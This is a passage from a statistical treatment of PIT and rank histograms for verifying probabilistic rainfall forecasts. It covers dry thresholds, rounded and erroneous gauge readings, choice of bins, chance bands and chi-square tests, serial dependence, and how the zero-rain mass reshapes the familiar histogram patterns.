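Ensembles need the same treatment, because weather models often produce traces of rain that no gauge would register. Suppose five members give 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 2 and 7 mm and the gauge reads zero. Without a threshold there are no ties, and the observation has rank 1. With a threshold of 0.2 mm, the first three members become zeros, and the rank is a random draw from 1 to 4. If this happens on many days, the untreated histogram piles up on the left. A real fault in the forecasts can produce much the same shape. *Increasing the accuracy and resolution of precipitation forecasts using deep generative models* (2022) shows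 a rank histogram of interpolated global forecasts that is far from flat, and links this to the "drizzle bias" of coarse models, which too often predict rain when there is none. Applying the same threshold to the ensemble and the gauge readings removes the traces that a gauge can't register. If the pile-up on the left remains, the ensemble predicts measurable rain too often.

Lemaire and colleagues set values under 0.1 mm to zero in both predictions and observations. Models being compared may each have a different smallest rainfall amount, so *IRENE* (Camilletti, Franch and colleagues, 2026) applies one limit of 0.037 mm per hour to the radar data and every model.

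A long gauge record may also contain more than one threshold. Of the 70 Spanish gauges, 24 kept a threshold of 0.1 mm throughout the 15 years, 33 kept 0.2 mm, and 13 changed from 0.1 to 0.2 mm. To pool them, one can either set c to 0.2 mm everywhere, which discards some readings of 0.1 mm, or match c to the threshold in force at each gauge on each day. The first option is simpler and loses little unless the forecast is mainly meant to predict drizzle. The worst option is to mix thresholds and use a single p = F(0), because a change of instrument could then look like a change in forecast quality.

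### Rounded readings as intervals

Above the threshold, a tipping bucket still reports in steps. If the gauge counts only full buckets of 0.2 mm, a reading of 0.2 mm stands for any amount from 0.2 mm up to 0.4 mm. Using F(0.2) for the PIT always takes the lowest value in that range, which pushes the PIT values down and suggests forecasts with slightly too much rain. It is more accurate to treat the reading as an interval. If a reading stands for amounts between a and b, its PIT is

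F(a) + V × (F(b) − F(a)),

with V drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, or one can spread the case evenly over that range as in the interval PIT. This is the randomised PIT again, applied to the forecast distribution of what the gauge will report, which has a jump at every possible reading. A zero reading fits the same scheme: it covers no rain and everything below 0.2 mm, so its PIT lies between 0 and F(0.2), the dry threshold rule once more.

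Rounding matters more where the forecast curve is steeper. Under a forecast with dry probability p = 0.6 and a tail that halves every 4 mm, a reading of 0.2 mm covers the PIT range from 0.614 to 0.627, which is negligible in a ten-bin histogram. Under a drizzle forecast with the same p but a tail that halves every 0.4 mm, the same reading covers 0.717 to 0.800, most of the width of a bin. Coarser records, such as those in whole millimetres, cause the same problem on ordinary rainy days.

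The interval a reading represents depends on the recording rule. A reading of 3 mm represents 2.5 to 3.5 mm if the record is rounded to the nearest millimetre, and 3 to 4 mm if it counts only complete millimetres. For an ensemble, the analyst rounds the members by the gauge's rule and then breaks the resulting ties at random. Radar data need similar care because they can also be recorded in steps. The German radar product that Metzl and colleagues use has steps of 0.5 dBZ.

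### Gauge error and the point in the grid box

Unlike rounding error, other measurement errors have no known limits. A forecast distribution describes the rain that falls, but gauge readings vary more because they include instrument error. More readings than expected therefore fall in the tails of the forecast distribution, and the PIT histogram becomes U-shaped, as it would if the forecasts were underdispersed.

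Suppose rain is certain and the logarithm of the true amount follows the forecast, a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5. The gauge adds an independent error to the logarithm with standard deviation 0.25, roughly a 25% error in the amount. The readings then have a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.56 around the forecast centre, and the first and last tenths of the histogram each hold 12.6% of the cases instead of 10%. If better forecasts halve the forecast standard deviation to 0.25 and remain perfectly calibrated, the same gauge error raises the share in each of those bins to 18%. Gauge error therefore makes sharper forecasts look worse calibrated, and short-range forecasts are the most affected.

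An analyst who knows the size of the error can add it to the forecast, either by widening the distribution or by giving each ensemble member its own random error. In the example, this makes the histogram flat. The error has to be estimated independently of the histogram, because increasing it until the U-shape disappears would also hide any real underdispersion. A gauge that consistently reads too low instead makes the forecasts appear to have a wet bias, because its readings fall low in the forecast distributions.

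The mismatch between a point and an area can be much larger than gauge error. A weather model forecasts an average over a grid box, while a gauge samples a few hundred square centimetres of it. If a thunderstorm drops 10 mm on one fifth of a box and leaves the rest dry, the box average is 2 mm. An ensemble whose 50 members all forecast between 1 and 3 mm predicts this average very well, but a gauge at a random place in the box reads 10 mm with probability 0.2 and zero with probability 0.8. Over many such storms, 80% of the observations have rank 1, 20% have rank 51, and none fall in between. The histogram therefore indicates severe underdispersion and a wet bias, although the gauge readings average exactly 2 mm.

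When a raw ensemble is checked against gauges, a U-shaped histogram shows that the ensemble is too narrow to serve as a forecast for the gauge site, which may be all that a local user wants to know. The ensemble may still be wide enough for the quantity it forecasts. Statistical postprocessing with station data can correct for the difference in scale by estimating how widely point readings scatter around the model's values.

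Another way to avoid the mismatch between point gauges and grid-box forecasts is to compare the forecasts with area averages. Besides gauges, Vogel and colleagues used satellite-based rainfall estimates, which they averaged over the same boxes as the forecasts. These estimates have their own errors, and the product they chose has a small dry bias, so correct forecasts would look slightly too wet against it. If the histogram is strongly U-shaped against both gauges and satellite estimates, the mismatch cannot be the whole explanation.

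## Choosing the bins and judging whether the histogram is flat

Even perfectly calibrated forecasts usually produce uneven bars, because of random variation in a finite record. How much unevenness to expect depends on the number of bins, the number of cases, the version of the PIT and how strongly the cases depend on one another.

It helps to scale the bars so that the expected height is 1, because histograms with different numbers of bins or cases then share a vertical scale. If N of the n cases fall in a given bin and there are k bins, the bar's scaled height is h = kN/n. In a ten-bin histogram of 1,000 cases, a bin with 119 cases has a bar of height 1.19, which means it holds 19% more cases than expected.

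### The spread that chance alone produces

Suppose the forecasts are perfect, the cases are independent and each has a single PIT value, randomised on dry days. Each case then has probability 1/k of falling in a given bin, so the count N is binomial, with mean n/k and variance n(1/k)(1 − 1/k). Multiplying by k/n gives the standard deviation of the scaled height:

√((k − 1)/n).

With 1,000 cases and ten bins, the count in each bin has mean 100 and standard deviation √90 = 9.5. About 95% of such counts lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, so a count from 81 to 119 is ordinary. The table gives this range for scaled heights.

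| Independent cases | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.61–1.39 | 0.41–1.59 | 0.15–1.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.88–1.12 | 0.81–1.19 | 0.73–1.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.96–1.04 | 0.94–1.06 | 0.91–1.09 |

The scores tutorial lists the scaled heights of the 20 histogram bars for a perfect forecaster with 10,000 simulated cases. They range from 0.94 to 1.08, all inside the band.

These limits apply to one bar at a time. With ten bars, the chance that at least one falls outside its 95% band is roughly 40%, even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. To keep that chance near 5%, each bar needs a 99.5% band. For 1,000 cases and ten bins, that band runs from about 73 to 127 cases.

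### How many bins

Heinrich (2020), in *On the number of bins in a rank histogram*, studied how people judge flatness by eye. More than 15 statisticians judged whether the data behind 432 histograms, each with five to ten bins, were uniform. About four in five of their decisions matched a simple rule, which rejects a histogram if the average of (h − 1)² over the bars exceeds 0.1, where h is a bar's height relative to that of a flat histogram.

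For perfect forecasts, the expected value of that average is (k − 1)/n, where k is the number of bins and n the number of cases. With 100 cases and ten bins this is 0.09, so chance alone brings the histogram close to rejection. With five bins it is 0.04. In Heinrich's simulations with 100 cases, the false-alarm rate was above 33% with more than nine bins and about 5% with five.

Heinrich recommends about ten bins at most, and five or fewer if there are under 100 cases. Three bins are enough to show a slope, a U-shape or a hump, but two would hide a symmetrical U-shape because half the cases would fall in each. An analyst comparing several forecasting systems should use the same number of bins for all of them, which the unified PIT allows even if their ensemble sizes differ.

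For rainfall, the zero mass also limits what extra bins can show. If every forecast in a dry season has p above 0.8, all the wet days fall in the last two of ten bins. The other eight contain only dry days, spread between 0 and p, so splitting those bins further adds no information about rainfall amounts.

### Patterns that coarse bins hide

*On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression* (Biegert, Resin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a large record can justify a second, finer histogram. Isotonic distributional regression uses past forecasts and outcomes to turn a single-valued forecast into a distribution, assuming only that high outcomes are more likely when the forecast is higher. Earlier studies had mostly reported that its forecasts were well calibrated, usually based on histograms with 10 to 20 bins.

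Biegert and colleagues applied the method to three-day wind forecasts from an AI weather model, on a global grid of 64 by 32 points with 732 forecast times in 2020, which gave about 1.5 million PIT values. With 100 bins, the histogram had spikes at 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/4, and clusters of spikes near 0 and 1. A histogram with 17 bins largely hid them.

The spikes come from how the method pools past cases. For each wind speed, it groups neighbouring past forecasts and sets the CDF to the share of outcomes in the group that did not exceed that speed. If three of the six outcomes in a group did not exceed it, the PIT is 3/6, or 1/2. Any group with an even number of cases can produce 1/2, but only groups whose size is a multiple of seven can produce 3/7. Fractions with small denominators are therefore more common, with a frequency roughly proportional to 1/denominator. A simulation with skewed,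 gamma-distributed outcomes gave the same pattern.

The fault comes from the pooling rather than anything peculiar to wind, so rainfall forecasts made this way should have it too. Biegert and colleagues cite several studies that used the method for rainfall in Africa, but they did not examine rainfall themselves. The spikes would probably be weaker for rainfall. The PIT for dry days is spread over the whole range from 0 to p, so only wet days can form spikes, at values above p. Rounded gauge readings blur those spikes too, because a new reading often equals a past one, where the CDF jumps.

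Smoothing the distributions with a bell-shaped kernel removed the spikes in the wind forecasts, but introduced other departures from flatness. For rainfall, such a kernel would also spread the probability of exactly zero over small positive and negative amounts, so that probability would have to be excluded from the smoothing.

A 100-bin histogram is of little use for a short record. With 1,000 cases, each bar has an expected count of 10 and a standard deviation of about 3, so only a very large spike would stand out. It is sensible to judge flatness with ten bins or fewer, and to add a fine histogram when there are tens of thousands of cases.

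### Why the interval PIT needs its own band

The binomial band is wrong for the interval PIT, which spreads each dry day evenly from 0 to p. Suppose 1,000 independent cases have perfect forecasts, all with p = 0.9. The number of dry days has mean 900 and standard deviation √(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 9.5. Each dry day adds one ninth to each of the first nine bars, so these bars have the same height, with mean 100 and standard deviation 9.5/9 = 1.05. The last bar holds the wet days and has the full standard deviation of 9.5.

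The correct 95% band for the first nine bars is therefore about 98 to 102, not the binomial band of 81 to 119. If 880 days are dry, each of those bars has a height of 97.8, which is 2.1 standard deviations too low even though the bars look flat against the binomial band.

More generally, a perfect forecast adds a variance of (1 − p)/(pk²) to the count in a bin that lies wholly below p, and (1/k)(1 − 1/k) to one wholly above it. For independent cases these variances add up. The bin containing p falls between the two formulas, and in a real record p changes daily, so it is easier to simulate the band from the forecasts themselves:

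1. For each case, draw a random number u uniformly between 0 and 1. If u is at most p, treat the day as dry. Otherwise treat it as wet, with PIT equal to u.
2. Build the histogram from these simulated days by the same method as the real one.
3. Repeat at least 1,000 times, and for each bar take the range that contains the middle 95% of its heights.

If the observations are rounded, step 1 requires a rainfall amount. The analyst converts each wet u to the amount at which F reaches u, applies the gauge's rounding and threshold, and then calculates the PIT interval.

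Bröcker (2008) pointed out in *On reliability analysis of multi-categorical forecasts* that rank histograms need some indication of how far a reliable forecast would depart from flatness by chance, and a band of this kind provides one. But the recipe above draws every case independently, and real rainfall cases often are not independent.

### Stations, days and lead times that move together

A storm that the forecasts missed gives high PIT values at every gauge it crosses, so treating the gauges as independent makes the band too narrow. Suppose the record covers s gauges, different days are independent, and ρ is the average correlation between two gauges in whether their PIT values fall in a given bin. The variance of that bar's height is then 1 + (s − 1)ρ times what it would be if the gauges were independent.

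With 50 stations, 100 days and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 5.9, so the 5,000 PIT values are equivalent to about 850 independent ones. The 95% band for a ten-bin histogram widens from 0.92–1.08 to 0.80–1.20. Adding more stations soon helps little, because if ρ stays at 0.1, each day is equivalent to at most ten independent cases, however many stations there are.

Wet days cluster, but that alone does not make the PIT values of successive days dependent. Diebold and colleagues proved that correct one-step-ahead forecasts have independent PIT values. Bröcker (2018), in *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence*, showed that the same holds for the ranks of a reliable ensemble, provided the forecaster knew all the previous forecasts and observations. The values are independent because the forecast has already used the information in earlier days. The climatological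 forecaster's PIT values, by contrast, come in runs of high and low values, as the weather does, even when their histogram is flat.

Dependence also arises at longer lead times. Five-day forecasts issued on Monday and Tuesday both miss any unexpected developments between Tuesday and Saturday. Bröcker showed that with a lead time of L steps, the ranks of a reliable ensemble can depend on each other only if they are fewer than L steps apart. Dividing the number of cases by L therefore gives a rough effective sample size, which Bröcker and Bouallègue (2020) call very pessimistic in *Stratified rank histograms for ensemble forecast verification under serial dependence*. By this estimate, their 361 winter days of five-day temperature forecasts amount to only about 72 independent cases.

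Pooling lead times creates still more overlap, because a single cloudburst counts five times if the one-day to five-day forecasts for each date go into one histogram. Using a separate histogram for each lead time avoids this and shows whether calibration worsens with lead time.

Resampling whole days preserves the dependence between stations. Each resample draws as many days as the original data contain, at random with replacement, and keeps all the stations and lead times for each day drawn. The analyst recomputes the histogram for each resample and takes the middle 95% of the heights for each bar. This range surrounds the observed height rather than the flat line at 1, so a bar counts as a departure from flatness if its range excludes 1.

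When days depend on each other, the analyst should draw blocks of consecutive days instead of single days. The blocks should be considerably longer than the lead time, because every cut between blocks breaks some of the dependence. But longer blocks leave fewer to draw from. Three 90-day winters divided into ten-day blocks give only 27 blocks, so the resulting limits are rough.

### The chi-square test and the reliability index

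The usual formal test adds up the squared deviations of the bars. For counts N₁ to Nₖ, the chi-square statistic is

χ² = Σ (Nⱼ − n/k)² / (n/k),

which equals n times the average of (h − 1)². With independent cases and single PIT values, perfect forecasts give a statistic that approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For the 20 bars in the scores tutorial, χ² is 19.6 with 19 degrees of freedom, a p-value of about 0.42 and no sign of miscalibration.

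The χ² test ignores the order of the bars. *flatness package, illustrated with weather ensemble forecasts*, a guide to an R package, shows this with 420 random ranks in 21 bins. Sorting the bars from lowest to highest gives an ordinary histogram an obvious slope, but χ² stays at 26.7 (p ≈ 0.14).

Jolliffe and Primo's test, which the package implements, splits χ² into parts that correspond to chosen shapes, such as a slope or a U. Take 100 cases in five bins, with counts of 14, 17, 20, 23 and 26. The total is χ² = 90/20 = 4.5, which has a p-value of 0.34 with four degrees of freedom. To measure the slope, multiply the deviations from 20 by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and add them up:

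12 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 12 = 30.

Dividing the square of this sum by 20 × (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) = 200 gives 4.5 again. The slope accounts for the entire statistic but uses only one degree of freedom, so its p-value is 0.034. The same five counts in the order 20, 26, 14, 23, 17 have a slope component of only 0.4. The analyst has to choose which shapes to test for before seeing the histogram, and allow for the number tested.

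Neither version works in its standard form with the interval PIT. In the example with p = 0.9 on all 1,000 days, the first nine bars rise and fall together, and the χ² formula reduces to (number of dry days − 900)²/90. This statistic has one degree of freedom, while the standard test assumes nine. With 880 dry days it is 4.4, which is above the correct 5% limit of 3.8 but far below the limit of 16.9 for nine degrees of freedom. Simulating the statistic along with the band gives the right limit.

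The reliability index adds up absolute deviations instead of squares:

RI = Σ |Nⱼ/n − 1/k|.

*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) uses the reliability index to rank competing wind forecasts and credits it to Delle Monache and colleagues (2006). The index is 0 for a perfectly flat histogram, and half its value is the share of cases that would have to change bins to make the histogram flat. Like χ², it ignores the order of the bars.

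The index also has no fixed value that counts as good, because even perfectly calibrated forecasts have an average index of about √(2(k − 1)/(πn)) by chance, for n independent cases in k bins. With ten bins, this average is 0.08 for 1,000 cases and 0.24 for 100. The package guide gives both measures for five sets of postprocessed temperature forecasts, with 731 days and 31 ranks. The chance average there is 0.16.

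| Forecast set | χ² | Reliability index |
|---|---|---|
| CWAO | 104.5 | 0.246 |
| ECMF | 85.1 | 0.247 |
| RKSL | 54.2 | 0.227 |
| DEMS | 36.0 | 0.167 |
| EGRR | 35.4 | 0.181 |

The reliability index of 0.167 for DEMS is almost exactly what chance would produce. CWAO and ECMF have nearly the same index, but CWAO's χ² is much higher, largely because squaring the deviations gives extra weight to the one very tall bar at the end of its histogram, which holds 63 cases instead of the expected 24.

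With very large records, a small p-value may mean little in practice. If scaled heights typically differ from 1 by 0.03, χ² is 0.9 for 1,000 cases but 90 for 100,000. The second result is very strong evidence of a fault that few users would notice. A p-value should therefore always be reported with the histogram or the reliability index, which show the size of the departure from flatness.

### The PIT mean and variance

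A uniform distribution between 0 and 1 has mean 1/2 and variance 1/12, or about 0.083. The scores package reports the mean and variance of the PIT values. A mean above 1/2 suggests forecasts with too little rain, and a variance above 1/12 suggests forecasts that are too narrow. For n independent randomised PIT values from perfect forecasts, the standard deviations of the sample mean and variance are about √(1/(12n)) and √(1/(180n)). With 1,000 cases, a mean from 0.482 to 0.518 and a variance from 0.079 to 0.088 are therefore ordinary for perfect forecasts.

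The variance of the interval PIT must include each dry day's whole interval, from 0 to p, which has a mean square of p²/3. Chance variation is also smaller than with randomised values, so the limits should again come from simulation.

Both numbers can be right when the histogram is clearly wrong. Consider ten bars with the scaled heights

1.3, 1, 0, 1, 1.7, 1.7, 1, 0, 1, 1.3.

The mean is 1/2 by symmetry, and the variance is exactly 1/12, although two bars are empty. The variance can also mislead when the forecasts are biased. If the histogram rises in a straight line from 0 at the left to 2 at the right, the variance is 1/18, which would suggest forecasts that are too wide. This low variance reflects only the shift of the mean. Measuring the spread around 1/2 avoids the confusion, because the average squared distance from 1/2 is still 1/12.

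The package's alpha score is the area between the PIT diagram and the diagonal. It responds to departures of any shape, but because it has no sign, it doesn't distinguish forecasts of too much rain from forecasts of too little.

### Tests that allow for dependence

Bröcker's 2018 test corrects the shape components of χ² for overlapping lead times. For a slope, each case receives a score that rises steadily with its rank, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under a flat distribution. If the cases are independent, the sum of the scores divided by √n has variance 1. With a lead time of L, its variance is approximately

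1 + 2(r₁ + r₂ + … + r₍L−1₎),

where r₁ is the correlation between scores one step apart, r₂ two steps apart, and so on. Dividing the squared sum by this variance restores the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. If the correlations fall in a straight line from 1 at lag zero to 0 at lag L, the variance equals L, which agrees with the rough rule of dividing the sample by the lead time.

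Bröcker tried the method on a simulated series with strong persistence and a seven-member ensemble that was reliable by construction. At a lead time of ten steps, with 100 cases, the ordinary χ² test gave a p-value of 0.0019 and would have wrongly rejected the forecast as unreliable. The corrected test gave 0.72. In a second experiment, with a simulated fluid, a lead time of 20 steps and 300 cases, the correction made little difference. The estimated variance for the slope was only 1.27, and the p-value rose from 0.27 to 0.33. Estimating the correlations is therefore better than assuming worst-case correlations, if the record is long enough.

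*Uniform calibration tests for forecasting systems with small lead time* (Bröcker, 2022) describes tests that use neither bins nor the PIT histogram. They apply to one-step-ahead forecasts of a probability, a mean or a quantile. For the probability of rain, one sorts the days by forecast probability f, sets Y to 1 on wet days and 0 on dry ones, and keeps a running total of Y − f. Dividing this total by the square root of the sum of f(1 − f) over all days gives a path that behaves like a random walk if the forecasts are calibrated. The test rejects calibration at the 5% level if the path ever goes beyond about ±2.24. In simulations of calibrated forecasts with 91 to 728 cases, the tests rejected calibration 3.2% to 5.1% of the time.

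Because the path follows the forecast values, it can reveal errors that cancel over the whole record. Bröcker found an example in 1,000 one-day temperature forecasts for Nuremberg. Overall, the temperature was below the forecast median about half the time, and a test of that frequency alone gave a p-value of about 0.2. But the temperature was below the median too often when the forecast was low and too rarely when it was high, and the new test gave a p-value of 0.001.

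The theory for testing quantiles applies only when no single forecast value has positive probability, but rainfall forecasts give a positive probability p to zero rain. When p is at least 0.5, the median forecast is zero, and the chance of not exceeding it is p rather than one half. One can restrict a quantile test to days when p is below the quantile's level, or instead test the forecast probability of exceeding a fixed amount.

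For a lead time of L steps, Bröcker suggests splitting the record into L series, each containing every L-th case, and testing them separately. The analyst rejects calibration only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/L, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%. For five-day forecasts issued daily, this means five series and a limit of 0.01. The same split makes the ordinary χ² test usable for a reliable ensemble, but the series are shorter and the limit is stricter. None of these corrections accounts for dependence between neighbouring stations, so for a pooled network the analyst can test each station separately or resample whole days.

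## Reading the shape of the histogram

When a histogram is less flat than chance would explain, its shape suggests what is wrong with the forecasts. The usual interpretations are based on continuous quantities such as temperature. For rainfall, the probability mass at zero changes several of the shapes, and the same shape can have more than one cause.

### The classic shapes

A low PIT value means that the observation fell low in its forecast distribution. An excess of cases on the left of the histogram therefore indicates a wet bias (too much rain in the forecasts), and an excess on the right indicates a dry bias. The histogram is U-shaped if the forecast distributions are too narrow, because too many observations fall in the tails, and has a hump in the middle if they are too wide.

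The scores tutorial demonstrates these shapes with six simulated forecasters. The simulation is the same as in the clipped-normal example, but without the clipping, so each outcome comes from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and standard deviation 1. One forecaster issues exactly that distribution. Two others shift it up or down by 0.3, and another two change its standard deviation to 1.3 or 1/1.3. The sixth, a climatological forecaster, always issues a distribution with mean 0 and variance 2.

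A short formula gives the expected histograms. If a forecast is too high by b and its standard deviation is s times the true one, the share of PIT values at or below u is Φ(b + s·z), where Φ is the standard normal CDF and z is the standard normal quantile for u. For the narrow forecaster, b is 0 and s is 1/1.3. At u = 0.1, z is −1.28, so s·z is −0.99 and Φ(−0.99) is about 0.16. The first tenth therefore holds about 16% of the cases instead of 10%. The table gives the expected share in every tenth for the four miscalibrated forecasters.

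| Forecaster | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high by 0.3 | 0.163 | 0.131 | 0.117 | 0.107 | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.085 | 0.078 | 0.070 | 0.057 |
| Too low by 0.3 | 0.057 | 0.070 | 0.078 | 0.085 | 0.092 | 0.099 | 0.107 | 0.117 | 0.131 | 0.163 |
| Too narrow (1/1.3) | 0.162 | 0.097 | 0.085 | 0.079 | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.079 | 0.085 | 0.097 | 0.162 |
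| Too wide (1.3) | 0.048 | 0.089 | 0.111 | 0.123 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.123 | 0.111 | 0.089 | 0.048 |

The ideal and climatological forecasters both have flat histograms.

Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, attribute the U shape to prediction intervals that are too narrow and the hump to intervals that are too wide. The central 80% interval runs from the 10% to the 90% quantile, so it contains the outcomes with PIT values between 0.1 and 0.9. In the table, these make up 68% of the outcomes for the narrow forecaster and 90% for the wide one. For the two biased forecasters the figure is 78%, so checking interval coverage alone would barely reveal a bias that is clear in the histogram.

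Spread is harder to judge when the bias is large. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI model for ensemble weather forecasts, states that its reading of the U and the hump assumes a relatively small bias. For example, suppose a forecast is 1.3 times too wide and too high by 1.5 standard deviations of the outcome. The first three tenths of the histogram then hold 43%, 22% and 14% of the cases, and the bars keep falling to the right, so the excess width produces no hump. An analyst should remove a large bias before drawing conclusions about spread.

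Real histograms often mix the shapes. In *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, Marzban, Wang and colleagues examined 48-hour temperature and wind forecasts from a ten-member ensemble at 90 US stations. Most of their histograms combined a U with a slope. When they simulated reliable forecasts of a strongly persistent series, one run of 1,000 cases produced a clear slope by chance.

The two ends of a histogram can also have different causes. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen give an example where the outcomes are standard normal but the forecast is a generalised extreme value distribution with location 0, scale 1 and shape 0.5. The forecast's left tail is too light and its right tail far too heavy. The first tenth of the histogram holds 25% of the cases, the middle tenths form a low hump and the last tenth is practically empty. Correcting the average would leave both tails wrong, even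 though the tall first bar might suggest a wet bias.

### The step at the zero mass

Rainfall studies generally apply the classic interpretations unchanged. For example, Vogel and colleagues interpret a skewed histogram as bias, and Camilletti and colleagues interpret a steady slope as bias in the ensemble mean. Both break ties at zero correctly, but the probability mass at zero still affects the histogram's shape when the forecasts are miscalibrated.

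Start with a single fault, a wrong chance of rain. Suppose every forecast has the same zero mass p, while the true frequency of dry days is q. Let the histogram be scaled so that a flat one has height 1. To the left of p there are only dry days. They make up a share q of all cases and spread evenly over a range of width p, so the height there is

q/p.

To the right of p there are only wet days, and their pattern depends on the wet-case PIT, (F(y) − p)/(1 − p). This is the position of an observed positive amount within the forecast distribution of positive amounts. If W(v) is the share of wet days with a wet-case PIT of at most v, then for u above p the share of all cases with a PIT of at most u is

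q + (1 − q) × W((u − p)/(1 − p)).

The height of the histogram is the slope of this expression, which is

(1 − q)/(1 − p) × w((u − p)/(1 − p)),

where w is the height of the wet-case PIT histogram. If the forecasts of positive amounts are right, w is 1 everywhere and the right-hand side is flat too.

If p = 0.6 and q = 0.7, the height is 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 up to 0.6 and 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 beyond it. With ten bins, the first six bars each hold 11.7% of the cases and the last four each hold 7.5%. The forecasts have a wet bias because they give a 40% chance of rain when the true frequency is 30%. But the forecast amounts on wet days are right, so scaling them down would introduce a new error and leave p unchanged.

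The right-hand side of the histogram is very sensitive to errors in p when p is close to 1. In a dry region with p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, each of the first nine bars holds 8.9% of the cases and the last holds 20%. The only fault in this forecast is that it gives a 10% chance of rain when it should give 20%. Its distribution of positive amounts is perfect, but the tall last bar looks like a failure to predict heavy rain.

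### From a step to a slope

A step is easy to recognise because it is at p. In practice p changes from day to day, so the histogram averages many steps at different positions. Suppose that a third of the forecasts have p = 0.2, a third 0.5 and a third 0.8, and that in each group the true dry frequency is 0.1 higher than p. The forecasts of positive amounts are again perfect.

| PIT range | Height for p = 0.2, q = 0.3 | Height for p = 0.5, q = 0.6 | Height for p = 0.8, q = 0.9 | Average |
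|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.125 | 1.275 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.875 | 1.20 | 1.125 | 1.067 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.80 | 1.125 | 0.933 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.875 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.725 |

Three steps already make a regular staircase. With many different values of p the stairs can disappear altogether. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true dry frequency is q = p + 0.4p(1 − p), so that it is 0.6 when the forecast gives 0.5 and 0.936 when the forecast gives 0.9. Then q/p is 1 + 0.4(1 − p) and (1 − q)/(1 − p) is 1 − 0.4p. At a point u, forecasts with p above u contribute the first expression and the others contribute the second. Adding them up over all values of p gives a height of

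(1 − u) + 0.2(1 − u)² + u − 0.2u² = 1.2 − 0.4u.

The histogram falls in a straight line from 1.2 to 0.8. An analyst who knew only the classic shapes would conclude that the forecast amounts are too high, although every error is in the chance of rain. A steady slope in a rainfall histogram therefore does not show which part of the forecast is wrong.

The histogram is easier to interpret to the left of the smallest p in the record. Only dry days fall there, so the histogram is level apart from the noise of any random draws, and only its height is informative. That height is the average of q/p over the record, with q taken for days with the same forecast.

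### How censoring changes the familiar shapes

The forecast can also have the wrong width or location. For a censored forecast, these errors affect p as well as the amounts. Suppose the true rainfall is drawn from a standard normal distribution, with negative values set to zero, so half the days are dry. The forecast is also a censored normal distribution, is the same every day, and has one of the four errors from the scores tutorial.

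Censoring leaves the classic histogram unchanged to the right of p, because the wet days keep their old PIT values. All the cases to the left of p become dry days, and their PIT values spread evenly from 0 to p, so that part of the histogram becomes level at its former average height.

| Censored forecast | p | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
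| Too high by 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0.126 | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.085 | 0.078 | 0.070 | 0.057 |
| Too low by 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.103 | 0.117 | 0.131 | 0.163 |
| Too narrow (1/1.3) | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.077 | 0.079 | 0.085 | 0.097 | 0.162 |
| Too wide (1.3) | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.129 | 0.123 | 0.111 | 0.089 | 0.048 |

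The narrow forecast's histogram is missing the left arm of its U because that arm consisted of values far below zero, which look the same in the rainfall record as values just below zero. The histogram now has a level stretch, a shallow dip and a last bar of 0.162, almost the same as the 0.163 of the forecast that is too low. With 1,000 cases, the dip is barely outside the range expected by chance, so the tall last bar is the only obvious feature and underdispersion looks like a dry bias. Similarly, the wide forecast's histogram is missing half its hump, and its short last bar looks like a wet bias.

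A numerical summary of bias gives the same impression. Metzl and colleagues use the mean rank of the observation, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, with negative values when the forecasts predict too much rain. For a large ensemble, this is close to 2 × (mean PIT) − 1. It would be about 0.04 for the narrow censored forecast and −0.04 for the wide one. Without censoring, it would be 0 for both.

This appearance is partly correct. The narrow forecast has an average rainfall of 0.31, compared with a true average of 0.40, because censoring sets the lower half of the distribution to zero and a narrower upper half means smaller amounts. A normal distribution that is too narrow before censoring therefore produces a rainfall forecast that is too dry on wet days, with amounts too small by a factor of 1.3 at every quantile.

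The two descriptions lead to different corrections, however. If the analyst diagnoses a simple dry bias, they might shift the normal distribution upwards by about 0.17 to make the average rainfall correct. The zero mass p then falls from 0.50 to 0.41, although half the days are still dry. The histogram has a height of 1.21 to the left of 0.41, and its last tenth still holds 12.4% of the cases. The shift has made the forecast chance of rain, which was correct, too high, and has only partly corrected the upper tail. Widening the original distribution by a factor of 1.3 instead would have corrected the upper tail and kept the chance of rain correct.

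The left side of the histogram helps to tell these faults apart. A forecast that is too low has too high a zero mass, so the level stretch lies below 0.1, at 0.081 in the table. For the narrow forecast, the level stretch is at exactly 0.1 because p and q are both one half. This clue depends on p being one half. If the true mean before censoring is high enough to make the narrow forecast's p equal to 0.2, only the first two tenths are level, at 0.129 each, and the histogram keeps its U shape. If p is 0.8, the first eight tenths are level at 0.093 each, and the tall last bar is almost the only feature left.

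When p varies, the histogram is an average of such cases. In the clipped version of the tutorial's simulation, where μ changes at each time step, the narrow forecaster's histogram falls from about 11% in the first tenth to 8.5% in the sixth and seventh, then rises to 16% in the last. This is a U again, but with a taller right arm. The left arm comes from days on which the narrow forecast gave too high a chance of rain. When it gives a 10% chance of a dry day, for example, the true chance is 16%. Underdispersed rainfall forecasts therefore often produce a U with a taller right arm, and this shape does not by itself show an additional dry bias.

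### A U-shape without any error of spread

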